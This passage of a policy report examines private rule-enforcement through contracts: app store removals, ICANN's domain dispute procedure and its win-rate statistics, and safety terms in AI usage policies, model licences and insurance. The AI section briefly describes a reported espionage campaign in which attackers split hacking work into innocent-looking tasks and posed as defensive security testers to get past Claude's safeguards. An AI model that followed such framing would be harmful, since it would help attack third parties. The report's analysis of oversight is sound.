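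No court had ruled that ICEBlock was illegal. The US Constitution limits the government's power to suppress speech but does not stop a private company from enforcing a contract. A broad guideline therefore makes it easier for officials to get a company to remove an app when a judge might not order its removal. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Aaron sued federal officials on that principle in December 2025. He would still need to show that Bondi coerced Apple rather than merely persuaded it.

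The EU's changes reduce this risk only slightly, because an app in a rival store still needs Apple's notarisation. In 2025 Apple withdrew notarisation from iTorrent, a file-sharing app that Europeans could get through AltStore PAL, and cited government sanctions rules. If a security check is compulsory for every store, its operator can block an app in all of them.

### Rights that the contract did not provide

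Apple's developer agreement leaves the company in control of rules, account closures and appeals. European developers owe most of their additional protection to legislation.

A 2019 EU regulation required platforms to give a business written reasons when they removed its product or closed its account. Platforms usually had to give 15 days' notice of new terms and 30 days' notice before closing an account, with exceptions such as repeated violations. Larger platforms also had to run a free complaints system and name outside mediators. The Digital Services Act later extended the duty to give reasons and created the independent dispute bodies whose rulings Google declined to follow.

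The 2019 regulation tackled favouritism mainly through disclosure. A store had to describe the main factors in its search rankings and any advantages it gave its own products, but it could keep those advantages. The Digital Markets Act goes further by forbidding gatekeepers from unfairly ranking their own products above competitors' similar ones, or using competitors' confidential data against them.

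American developers depend more on lawsuits, which are slow and risky. Epic sued in 2020, but developers could not link to outside payment options without owing Apple a commission until May 2025. Apple won its claim for breach of contract, and the appeal court held that Epic had to pay some of Apple's legal fees. After the 2021 judgment, Apple refused to restore Epic's developer account. Epic could survive for years without iPhone customers in the United States because *Fortnite* was popular on other devices. A developer whose only product is an iPhone app would probably have gone out of business before the case reached an appeal.

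## Domain name disputes: decisions without a court

The domain name system uses outside panels to decide disputes, whereas card networks and app stores hear most appeals against their own decisions. If a trademark owner believes someone has registered its brand as a web address in bad faith, it can complain to one of five approved organisations, called providers. The provider appoints one or three panelists, who read both sides' written arguments and decide who gets the name. There is normally no hearing, and a decision usually takes about two months.

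The rules come from the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN adopted in August 1999. It first applied to names ending in .com, .net and .org. It now applies to more than two thousand endings, according to *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026).

### A promise in every registration

A person who wants a .com name buys it from a registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public. A registrar needs ICANN's accreditation to sell these names, and its agreement with ICANN requires it to include the UDRP in every customer's terms. The customer, or registrant, must therefore accept the procedure to get the name and cannot avoid it by choosing another registrar.

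The trademark owner has signed none of these contracts, yet it can start a case against any registrant. Hornle (2008), in *The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Procedure*, quotes the law professor Elizabeth Thornburg, who called the procedure a "contractually-mandated private system for the benefit of non-contracting parties". The wholesaler Jetro lost its case against MasterCard because it had no contract with the network. ICANN avoided this problem by making every registrant agree in advance to answer complaints from parties with whom it has no contract.

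Enforcement is also simpler than in the card industry. A panel can cancel a name or transfer it to the complainant, but it cannot award damages, so nobody has to collect money. The registrar already controls the record of who holds the name and only has to change that record to carry out the decision.

Registrars have good reasons to cooperate. Ignoring the policy would risk the accreditation they need to stay in business. The procedure also protects them from lawsuits accusing them of helping to infringe trademarks, as Philip Corwin, a lawyer who has long worked on ICANN policy, points out in CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*.

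### How ICANN got its power

A computer that looks up a web address starts with the root, a small file that shows where to find the records for each ending, such as .com. Two people cannot hold the same name, so someone has to keep a single authoritative list. Whoever controls the root can decide which endings exist and set conditions for using them.

Froomkin writes in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the US government acquired this control almost by accident, because it paid the contractors and researchers who ran the early system. By the late 1990s attractive .com names were running out, and speculators were registering companies' brands as domain names to sell to those companies. Trademark owners opposed new endings because they would give speculators more names to register. Foreign governments were uneasy about American control.

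In June 1998 the US Department of Commerce called for a private non-profit corporation to take over management of the domain name system. An international group soon set up ICANN in California, and the department lent it much of the government's authority. Network Solutions, the contractor that ran .com and sold most of its names, agreed to work with ICANN and help fund it. Other companies wanting to sell .com names had to accept ICANN's terms. Private contracts bound registrants to the dispute rule, but ICANN's control over who could sell names came from the government.

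Froomkin, a law professor, considered the arrangement illegal. The Commerce Department had earlier hoped to issue a regulation, but it would have needed authority from Congress, and people could have challenged the rule in court. Froomkin argued that ICANN's policies were "government regulation in all but name". In his view, if the department controlled ICANN, it was evading the American law that requires agencies to consult the public on new rules, and if ICANN was independent, the department had unconstitutionally given public power to a private group.

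The US government gave up its remaining oversight of the root in 2016, so the constitutional argument is now mostly of historical interest. Froomkin's complaint about representation is still more relevant. When ICANN imposed the UDRP, no member of its board represented individual registrants, who stood to lose their names under it.

### From complaint to transfer

A complainant has to prove three things:

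1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Bad faith includes registering a name to sell it to the trademark owner at an inflated price, to keep the owner from using it, or to divert the brand's customers to another site. These practices are called cybersquatting. A registrant has a legitimate interest if people already know them by the name, if they have used it for a genuine business, or if they use it fairly for a non-commercial purpose. The third test requires both registration and use in bad faith, so a complainant should lose if the registrant chose the name honestly and only misused it later.

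The World Wrestling Federation brought the first case under the policy. In October 1999 Michael Bosman registered worldwrestlingfederation.com, and three days later he offered to sell it to the federation for $1,000. The federation filed a complaint on 2 December with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that had recommended the policy and became its largest dispute-resolution provider.

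The name was obviously similar to the trademark, and Bosman had no claim to it. The harder question was whether he was "using" it, since he had not built a website. The panelist, M. Scott Donahey, decided that trying to sell the name to the trademark's owner counted as use. He ordered the transfer on 14 January 2000, 43 days after the federation filed.

A similar complaint at WIPO today covering up to five domain names would cost $1,500 with one panelist or $4,000 with three. The complainant pays the whole fee unless the registrant is the one who asks for three panelists. The two sides then split it, so the registrant pays $2,000, which may be far more than the name cost. Each side also pays its own lawyers.

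The registrar has two business days to lock the name and confirm who holds it. The provider then notifies the registrant, who has 20 days to respond. Once the provider appoints a panel, the panel has 14 days to decide. If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar waits ten business days and then carries it out, unless the registrant shows that they have gone to court.

Adjibi and colleagues cite research showing that nearly half of cases take longer than the 55 days ICANN gives as typical. They also found that registrars took an average of 28 business days to carry out a decision. More than 2,700 malicious domains stayed with the same registrants for up to four months after a panel had ordered their transfer. Even when the enforcer only has to change a record, someone needs to check that it does so on time.

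Litigation is usually much slower and more expensive than the UDRP. The carmaker Nissan spent years in American courts trying to take nissan.com from a man whose surname was Nissan, and he kept it. The UDRP might not have suited that dispute either, since he had a strong claim to his own name. But a trademark owner may be able to get the domain name of a fake bank website for a few thousand dollars, before a court would have reached a trial.

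### What a 95% win rate means

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). The total was only slightly above the 6,192 cases of 2023, and it includes disputes under policies similar to the UDRP for national domain endings. WIPO and its main competitor, the American company Forum, together issued 8,236 decisions. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reported that parties or providers ended more than 8% of UDRP cases before a decision, usually because of a settlement.

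Trademark owners win nearly all the cases that panels decide. The best recent figures come from *The Cost of Silence* (Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues), which analysed 42,306 disputes at all five providers. Each case began between July 2015 and November 2025, involved a single domain name and ended in a decision on the merits. Registrants kept the name in only about 5% of the cases and filed no response in 92%.

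That result could come from a procedure that works well or from one that is badly biased. Suppose trademark owners file 1,000 complaints, 950 against cybersquatters and 50 against honest registrants. If the panels decide every case correctly, the complainants win 95%. Now suppose only 800 complaints are against cybersquatters. If the panels transfer all of those names and wrongly transfer 150 of the 200 held by honest registrants, the complainants still win 95%.

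Even fair panels can be expected to rule for complainants at a high rate, because trademark owners choose which cases to bring and a sensible lawyer will advise against a weak one. The strength of the brand also seems to matter. IP Twins' *Are Short Domains More Resistant to Domain Disputes* (2026) reviewed 100 recent disputes over names of four letters or fewer and found that complainants lost 33. Short names are often ordinary abbreviations that many people could want for honest reasons.

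The author then hid the parties' names and asked a colleague to guess each complainant. The colleague guessed correctly in 25 of the 67 cases the complainant won, but in only one of the 33 it lost. IP Twins files complaints for trademark owners and has an interest in showing that panels are fair. But panels that automatically sided with trademark owners would probably not have rejected a third of these complaints.

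### Choosing the judge

The complainant also chooses which provider hears the case. Each provider earns a fee for every complaint it handles, so it has a commercial reason to seem friendly to complainants. Lawyers call the search for a favourable tribunal "forum shopping".

In 2000, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, published *Rough Justice*, one of the first studies of the problem. He compared each provider's share of the cases with how often complainants won there. Hornle repeated the comparison with figures from July 2006. The win rates in the table are lower than those above because the total includes withdrawn and settled cases.

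| Provider | Share of cases, 2000 | Complainants' win rate, 2000 | Share of cases, 2006 | Complainants' win rate, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 61% | 67.5% | 55.9% | 66.3% |
| National Arbitration Forum (now Forum) | 31% | 71.5% | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| eResolution | 7% | 44.2% | Closed in 2001 | – |
| CPR | – | – | 0.9% | 54.2% |
| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre | Not yet open | – | 0.7% | 54.1% |

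In both years, the providers with the lowest win rates for complainants handled very few cases. Mueller found that price did not seem to have much effect on which provider complainants chose. Location mattered more, since American complainants preferred the National Arbitration Forum and others preferred WIPO, but he concluded that the chance of winning had the strongest influence.

The two small providers in the 2006 figures had fewer than 200 cases each, so chance alone could shift their win rates by about eight percentage points, which is not quite enough to close the gap with WIPO. But they may also have received a different kind of case. The Asian centre, for instance, drew its cases from a different region, and its complainants may have had less famous brands.

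Mueller wanted registrars to choose the provider. Hornle points out that this could reverse the problem, because providers would then want to please registrars and their customers. Assigning cases at random would give neither side that influence, although the provider would still need panelists who can read the language of the case.

The provider alone chooses a single panelist, whereas both parties help choose a panel of three. In a 2001 study of 3,094 cases, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won about 83% of the time before a single panelist but 60% before a panel of three. He also found that six people had decided 53% of the National Arbitration Forum's single-panelist cases, and that complainants had won 94% of the cases those six decided. He recommended panels of three for every case in which the registrant responds.

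Undefended cases could explain the whole gap between 83% and 60% without any bias. A registrant who ignores the complaint will not ask for a larger panel or pay half its fee, so panels of three mostly hear cases that the registrant is fighting. If complainants won 60% of defended cases and 97% of undefended ones, regardless of panel size, then single panelists with 62% of their cases undefended would find for the complainant 83% of the time.

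The six busy panelists may have had a 94% rate because a high proportion of their cases were undefended. The concentration of cases among them is harder to explain, since a provider that wanted to avoid suspicion would have spread the work more evenly. Donahey, the panelist in the wrestling case, was among those who rejected the claims of forum shopping. Later comparisons of providers' win rates and market shares were inconclusive.

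Adjibi and colleagues (2026) studied the lawyers who file the complaints. They trained software to extract names, dates and other details from 90,153 English-language decisions published between December 1999 and August 2024. Some lawyers kept switching between providers, and their choices closely followed how often complainants had recently won at each. The researchers concluded that forum shopping may have affected up to a third of all disputes.

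The one-third figure is an upper limit, and the software sometimes made mistakes. In a test on 61 decisions, the software scored 80 out of 100 for identifying the complainant's lawyers, on a measure that counts both missed and false names. A lawyer might also switch providers because of fees, speed or a client's preference. Most importantly, the study provides evidence of how complainants behave, not of whether panels reach the wrong result. It still supports taking the choice of provider away from complainants, since a fair procedure should not give one party a reason to look for a friendlier judge.

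Many panelists are also trademark lawyers who represent clients in other disputes. That gives them useful expertise, but most of their clients are likely to be trademark owners. According to Hornle, panels have rejected the argument that trademark lawyers should not sit on them. Even Donahey thought it would look better if panelists did not represent clients in other UDRP cases. Panelists must declare conflicts of interest, but when Hornle wrote, a party could not challenge a panelist before an independent body.

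Adjibi and colleagues found only 43 possible conflicts of interest in the whole collection, which suggests that obvious conflicts are rare. Panelists could still be sympathetic to trademark owners in general, which would not show up as a link between a panelist and a party.

### Registrants who do not answer

Registrants' results depend heavily on whether they respond. In the 42,306 cases in *The Cost of Silence*, registrants with a lawyer won 53% of the time, those who defended themselves won 26%, and those who did not respond won 2.7%.

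A fair procedure would produce some of this gap. A fraudster with a fake bank website has no defence and no reason to respond, while a registrant with a good case is more likely to hire a lawyer. But an honest registrant may miss an email, struggle with the language of the complaint or fail to find help within 20 days.

Adjibi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing cases with similar facts. They used AI language models to extract the facts each panel had relied on, then grouped the cases that matched. They found 1,359 cases in which a registrant who did not respond lost, although registrants who responded had consistently won on matching facts.

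If all 1,359 decisions were wrong, silent registrants should have won about 6% of their cases instead of 2.7%. That would be a serious injustice to more than a thousand people and companies, but the panels would still have been right to transfer the great majority of undefended names. The true number of errors could be lower, because two cases that look alike in summary may differ in an important detail. It could also be higher, because the researchers could compare only the facts that panels wrote down, and a fact that would have saved a silent registrant may never have reached the panel.

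Mueller had raised a similar concern about two decades earlier, after analysing 3,362 disputes. He found that in up to 25% of undefended cases, the panel based its finding of bad faith solely on the registrant's silence.

That would break a promise made when ICANN adopted the policy, according to Kathryn Kleiman, a law professor who helped draft it and co-wrote *The Cost of Silence*. She told a meeting in March 2026 that registrants had given up the right to have disputes heard in a court near home. In return, they were supposed to keep their names if the complainant had a weak case, even if they did not respond (transcript of ICANN's *NCSG Policy Committee Work Session (2 of 2)*, 2026).

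### When the trademark owner acts in bad faith

A company can also abuse the procedure to take a name it has no right to, which is called reverse domain name hijacking. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three cases from 2026 in which the registrant had held the name for years before the complainant had any trademark rights.

In one case, the complainant wanted planetharvest.com, which was registered in 1999, but had registered its own trademark only in 2025. It offered $2,201 for the name, and the holder asked for $100,000. The complainant then filed a complaint, arguing that the high price proved bad faith. The panel disagreed because nobody could have registered the name in 1999 to exploit a trademark that did not yet exist. It found that the complainant itself had acted in bad faith.

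The registrant of ceoathlete.com won a similar finding without responding to the complaint. The panel could compare the date of the registration with the date of the trademark, and it noted that the complainant had a lawyer who should have done the same. A registrant who doesn't respond can therefore still win, at least when the complainant's own evidence defeats its case.

A panel that finds this kind of abuse must say so in its decision, but it cannot impose a fine or make the complainant pay the registrant's costs. The complainant loses its fee, its legal costs and perhaps some of its reputation. Suppose a complaint costs $5,000 in total and the name would otherwise cost $100,000. A company that cares only about money would file if it thought it had more than a 5% chance of winning.

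Panels rarely find abuse. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, reported such findings in 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025, which would be roughly 100 a year at WIPO and Forum. But if registrants win about 5% of cases, panels find abuse in perhaps a quarter of the complaints they reject. Panels are reluctant to find abuse when a case is merely weak, so the figure probably leaves out some complaints that the complainant should never have filed.

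ICANN would find it harder to fine a complainant than to take a name from a registrant, because the complainant is not bound by the registrar's terms and may have no domain name at stake. A provider could require a deposit before accepting a complaint and give it to the registrant if the panel finds the complaint abusive. Small trademark owners with good cases would have to pay more up front, but they would get the deposit back.

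### Going to court afterwards

Either side can take the dispute to a national court, before or after the panel decides. The court can reach its own conclusion, because a panel's decision does not have the force of an arbitration award. The best time for a losing registrant to file is during the ten business days before the transfer, because the registrar will then not transfer the name.

The barcelona.com dispute shows how much a court can change. Joan Nogueras registered the name in 1996 and later used it for a website about the city. In May 2000 Barcelona's city council, which owned many Spanish trademarks that included the word "Barcelona", complained to WIPO. In August a panelist ordered the name transferred to the council. Nogueras's company sued in Virginia within two weeks and lost at trial because the judge applied Spanish trademark law.

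In June 2003 a federal appeals court reversed that judgment and gave no weight to the panelist's decision. It held that American law applied, and that the company's registration was lawful because nobody can own a trademark in a purely geographical name under that law. The reversal came almost three years after the panel's decision, which had taken about ten weeks.

Nogueras's company could sue because the law Congress passed against cybersquatting in 1999 also lets a registrant who has lost a name ask a court to declare the registration lawful. Registrants in some other countries have no such right. In 2015, for example, England's High Court ruled that the UDRP itself does not give a losing registrant a claim. A right of appeal in a private procedure can be of little use if national law does not recognise it.

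The procedure also changes who has to sue. Before 1999 a trademark owner had to go to court to get a domain name. Now a panel can award the owner the name, and the registrant has to pay for a lawsuit to keep it. Hornle accepts that this shift is not unfair in itself, and it seems reasonable for most cybersquatters. But it makes the panel's mistakes expensive to correct, and few people would spend tens of thousands of dollars to save a hobby website.

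Thornburg thought these problems made the UDRP a bad model for other internet disputes. She objected that registrants had not truly consented to it, that its rules affected the two sides unequally, and that its designers had put speed ahead of a fair hearing. She wrote only a few years after the policy began, but her objection about consent still applies, since a registrant cannot get a .com name without accepting the policy.

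Zalnieriute (2020), in *Reinvigorating Human Rights in Internet Governance*, examines the procedure under international human rights law, because ICANN's bylaws now include respect for human rights among its core values. She argues that a panel can deprive someone of property without enough safeguards. One of her concerns is that panels have no clear rule for which country's law to apply. The Barcelona case shows the danger, since the winner depended on whether the judge used Spanish or American law.

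She proposes nine reforms, including a rule on which law applies, common standards for choosing panelists, disclosure of conflicts of interest, better notice to registrants, an appeal procedure and regular reviews of the policy. ICANN could adopt them without a new treaty or statute by putting them into the same contracts that spread the policy.

### A review that has not begun

ICANN has never completed a full review of the UDRP. In February 2016 the council that manages ICANN's policy for endings such as .com started a two-phase review of all ICANN's trademark protections. The first phase covered newer protections created for a large expansion of domain endings in 2012. The second was to cover the UDRP.

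In early 2016, CircleID published a guess that the first phase would take at least 12 to 18 months. It took the working group almost five years. ICANN approved the group's recommendations in January 2022 but had not fully carried them out by early 2026. Zalnieriute (2020) expected the second phase to begin that year.

In 2023 the council instead postponed the second phase by 18 months, according to ICANN GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN. Further delays followed, including one of six months from May 2025. In its motion for that delay, the council also asked ICANN to collect data on UDRP cases filed since 2012 (GNSO Council, 2025).

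Corwin, who co-chaired the first phase, reported for CircleID that as of June 2026 the council had not started writing a new charter for the second phase or set a date for it. At a meeting of domain registries and registrars in April, the organiser of a session on the review had planned a panel discussion, but no registry or registrar representative was willing to take part.

Corwin attributes the delay to the exhausting first phase, competing work and trademark owners' fear that a review would weaken the policy. Another, simpler reason may be that the current rules suit trademark owners, who win most cases, and registrars, who avoid lawsuits. The registrants with the most to gain from a change are scattered, and most will never face a complaint.

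While ICANN waited, WIPO carried out its own review with the Internet Commerce Association (ICA), a trade group for domain name investors, and they published the final report in December 2025. Their interests often conflict, because WIPO's main users are trademark owners and the ICA's members defend against many of the complaints. A proposal that both support is therefore more credible than one from either alone.

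The project team included panelists, lawyers for both sides and representatives of brand owners and registrants. It sorted more than two dozen topics into four groups, according to how much its members agreed and how easily ICANN could act. The members thought the policy generally worked well and did not need a complete rewrite. On some topics, they unanimously preferred to keep the rules unchanged.

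Everyone on the team supported an internal appeal in principle but disagreed about the details. An appeal would help registrants in countries where the courts will not hear their case, and it would be a cheaper way to correct a single panelist's mistake. The team could not agree on whether a complainant should have to prove only that the registrant either registered or used the name in bad faith, instead of both. Corwin suggests comparing outcomes under the UDRP with those under national policies that already use the looser test.

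Critics object that WIPO has assessed how well the policy works, when it also recommended the policy, earns fees from it and appoints panelists. At the March meeting, Kleiman asked whether an accredited provider could conduct a full and fair review of itself, and her audience said no. She also quoted three academics whom the project had consulted and later counted as civil society's contribution. They said they had not understood that a short conversation would be presented that way, and one of them, Konstantinos Komaitis, said he would not have taken part if he had known.

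Corwin, who helped found the ICA, also warns ICANN against simply adopting the report. He sees it as useful evidence for a proper review, and WIPO and the ICA have described it similarly. The ICA's members profit when domain names resell for high prices, unlike ordinary registrants who want to buy one.

Kleiman wants ICANN to commission an independent study of past decisions before it writes the charter. She recalled that similar data on one of the newer protections had ended much of the arguing in the first phase. The most useful study would probably retest a random sample of undefended cases. A lawyer would prepare the best honest defence for each registrant, and new panelists who did not know the original result would decide the case again. The share of decisions that changed would show much better than a count of wins how often registrants who don't respond lose names they should have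 kept.

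## Safety terms already found in AI contracts and insurance

Most safety terms in AI developers' contracts restrict what customers do with a model. Developers rarely promise customers anything about how they train, test or secure the model, at least in contracts the public can read. The table shows who can check compliance under each kind of contract and who can cut off the other side.

| Contract | Who can check | Who can cut off |
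|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, model on the developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Usage policy, model on a cloud company's or contractor's systems | Mainly the cloud company or contractor | The cloud company or contractor; the developer can withhold later models |
| Licence for a downloadable model | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Nobody; the supplier can sue |
| Cloud or investment contract with a developer | The cloud company or investor, if the contract gives it access | The cloud company can withdraw computing power; an investor can withhold further money |
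| Large customer's purchase contract | The customer | The customer can stop buying |
| Insurance policy | The insurer, before it offers cover and after a claim | The insurer can refuse a claim or decline to renew |

### From the developer to the end user

A usage policy is a set of contract terms that restrict what customers may do with an AI model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use the company's Claude models directly, businesses that build products on them, the end users of those products, and customers who reach the models through a cloud company or reseller. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

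One of Anthropic's rules forbids customers to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". Suppose a software firm rents Claude through a cloud company and builds an assistant for landlords. If a landlord asks it to monitor a former tenant's social media accounts and work out where she lives now, he has broken the rule, even if he has never heard of Anthropic.

Anthropic probably can't sue the landlord, whose only contract is with the software firm, but it can act against the firm. Even if Anthropic only suspects a violation, it may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. The firm therefore has a reason to put a similar rule in its own terms and watch for landlords who break it. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, a help page for these businesses, describes committed partners as "a second line of defense".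 Apple uses the same method when it requires a social media app to moderate its users.

Someone still has to notice the landlord's request. Anthropic monitors use of its own service and runs safeguards there that block some answers as the model produces them. It sees much less when a cloud company runs the model. Amazon rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service and, according to the Bedrock documentation, the models' developers have no access to customers' prompts. Amazon would therefore hold most of the evidence that somebody had broken Anthropic's rule.

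Some of the policy's other terms look more like card security requirements. For example, if a business uses Claude to advise people on medical treatment, a qualified person must review the advice first, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. If Claude controls dangerous equipment, the equipment itself must enforce limits such as those on speed and force, whatever commands Claude sends. It must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

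These are sensible rules, but Anthropic can't confirm from text alone that a doctor read the advice or that a robot arm has a working limiter. An assessor would have to visit the clinic or factory to check.

Anthropic also makes exceptions for security researchers and life scientists, who can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, because the same request may be harmless from one customer and dangerous from another. Anthropic decides who qualifies and, like Apple, can change its rules without a vote. In a 2025 revision, it reworded its surveillance rules and said that what it allowed had not changed. The November 2026 version bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which goes well beyond what the law requires of customers.

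### What developers report about enforcement

Developers publish some information about the accounts they ban, much of it as case studies. In October 2025 OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies. These included scams, influence campaigns and hacking groups.

A month later Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. They had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts it found and notified the organisations.

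That trick exploited an exception that any reasonable policy needs. Anthropic's current rules allow security testing if the system's owner has authorised it, but a model can't easily verify that a user has the owner's permission. The case also shows that a developer that can see what its model is doing can catch a sophisticated customer, though here only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

Ban figures, like the app stores' rejection figures, do not show how much misuse goes unnoticed. Developers also choose which cases to write up. Outside testers could measure detection more directly by opening accounts, attempting a fixed list of forbidden tasks and recording how long each account stayed open, much as the Tech Transparency Project tested the app stores. They would need the developer's permission, since the policy forbids attempts to get around the developer's safeguards.

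A ban also has very little effect on some users. The landlord's software firm might have to rebuild its product, but a scammer can switch to another company's model or download one.

### Licences for downloadable models

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. Users then run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot see their prompts or turn the model off.

Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable use policy, and anyone who passes a model on must include the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. This creates a chain of contracts much like the card industry's, but Meta has no central point at which it can cut off users who break the terms.

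In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy banned military uses, and the company said this one was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

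Other developers do not try to control how their models are used. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use.

A licence can still influence a company that has lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect. A bank is unlikely to build a product on a model if the licence forbids that use, because the supplier could sue and the bank's auditors might object. Criminals and foreign armies have much less reason to care. Some users lack the hardware to run a large model, so they rent the hardware from a cloud company. That company can identify its customers and enforce its own rules, so a chokepoint sometimes reappears.

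### What clouds, investors and customers ask of developers

The contracts above impose duties on the people who use a model. Terms on how a developer trains, tests and secures the model would have to come from a party the developer depends on, such as a cloud company, an investor or a very large customer.

The best public evidence concerns a customer, the US Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the checks Anthropic went through to supply the department. Officials spent 18 months vetting the company before they cleared it to support top secret work. Claude also had to pass a federal security programme for cloud services. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model Anthropic offers before they approve it for operations. Anthropic answers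 their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

That is a real check on the developer, because the department can refuse the product. But the department tests a model for its own purposes, and a model can suit a military network and still pose risks to people elsewhere. Few other customers could demand as much. An ordinary business usually accepts the developer's standard terms and perhaps asks for a certificate under a general security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001.

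Cloud companies probably have more power, because a frontier developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips and only a few companies can rent out that many. They have cut off customers before. Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, the same month Apple and Google removed its app. However, no cloud company seems to have publicly cut off a frontier developer because of how it tested or secured a model.

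A threat to cut off a developer would not be very credible, since the biggest cloud companies are also the developers' investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported that the developers in these three partnerships had agreed by contract to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. A partner that cut off a developer would therefore lose a large customer and damage its own investment.

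Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to review important models before release. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft had the power to insist on the review but skipped it, and the public found out more than a year later.

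Public contracts rarely include terms on training and testing because developers usually write the contracts. A ban on misuse protects the developer from lawsuits and bad publicity, but a promise to test every model in a particular way would give customers grounds to sue if the developer broke it. Developers publish safety frameworks that describe such tests, but a customer can seldom enforce one unless the contract refers to it. Private contracts between developers and their partners may contain stricter terms, but outsiders cannot know how many do.

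### Insurance as a private regulator

An insurance policy is a contract that can also include a standard. The insurer can require an audit before it offers cover, charge less to a company that passes, and exclude the risks it considers unacceptable.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, and this creates a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $150,000 to cover its costs and make a profit. If better testing halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium, the retailer saves $75,000 a year, so it will pay for any testing that costs less than that. Without the testing, the retailer would pay the higher premium every year, whereas a merchant that neglects card security pays the largest charges only if hackers break in.

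The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, has created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An accredited auditor examines the policies and controls of the company seeking certification. Testers also attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or obeys malicious instructions. A certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests must take place at least every three months.

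Schellman, which also assesses companies against the card security standard, was the first accredited auditor. Early adopters included ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, and UiPath, which sells office automation.

The frequent tests are better than a yearly audit because an agent can change overnight if the business switches to a new model. Target's card data was already leaking ten weeks after its assessor certified the company. Insurance could also reduce the kind of conflict of interest seen in card security checks, where an assessor keeps its fee even if it passes a careless merchant. An insurer that covers a careless company has to pay for the damage.

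That advantage depends on who bears the loss. A firm that writes the standard and arranges cover may earn fees and commissions while other insurers pay the claims. It then has much the same reason to be lenient as a card assessor. The company that wants the certificate also pays for the audit. AIUC-1 has requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic harm, but most businesses with agents rent the underlying model. They can test what it does, but they can't show an auditor how the developer trained it or protected its weights.

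Older kinds of insurance give some reason for caution. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics company, International Control Services. The company had stated in its application that it required a second login check. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the check protected only the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers had accepted the company's answer and investigated it only when faced with a claim, much as the card networks do with merchants' questionnaires.

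### Exclusions and losses that arrive together

Many insurers would rather avoid AI risks than regulate them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point.

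Exclusions could help a standard spread. A business whose ordinary policy excludes AI losses may look for specialist cover, and the specialist insurer can require tests. But the business can also keep using the AI without that cover. It is more likely to buy the cover if a customer or lender requires proof of insurance in a contract, and then the pressure comes mainly from the customer or lender.

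Insurers have good reason to worry about losses that arrive together. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, it can expect about ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, more than 20 will occur in fewer than one year in 500, so a $20 million reserve is nearly always enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model, and a single flaw would hit them all at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $1 billion, and its reserve covers 2% of that. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

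The worst risks from frontier models are even harder to insure. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and the models change faster than claims accumulate. A developer also has little reason to insure against more than it could lose. If a company worth $20 billion causes $500 billion of harm, its owners lose at most $20 billion, so a policy for the full amount would mostly protect other people at the company's expense. Some proposals would therefore make such insurance compulsory.

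Insurance seems most promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an AI customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. Insurers can learn from those claims and adjust their prices. They are much less likely to discover in time that a developer's tests for biological weapons risks are too weak.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

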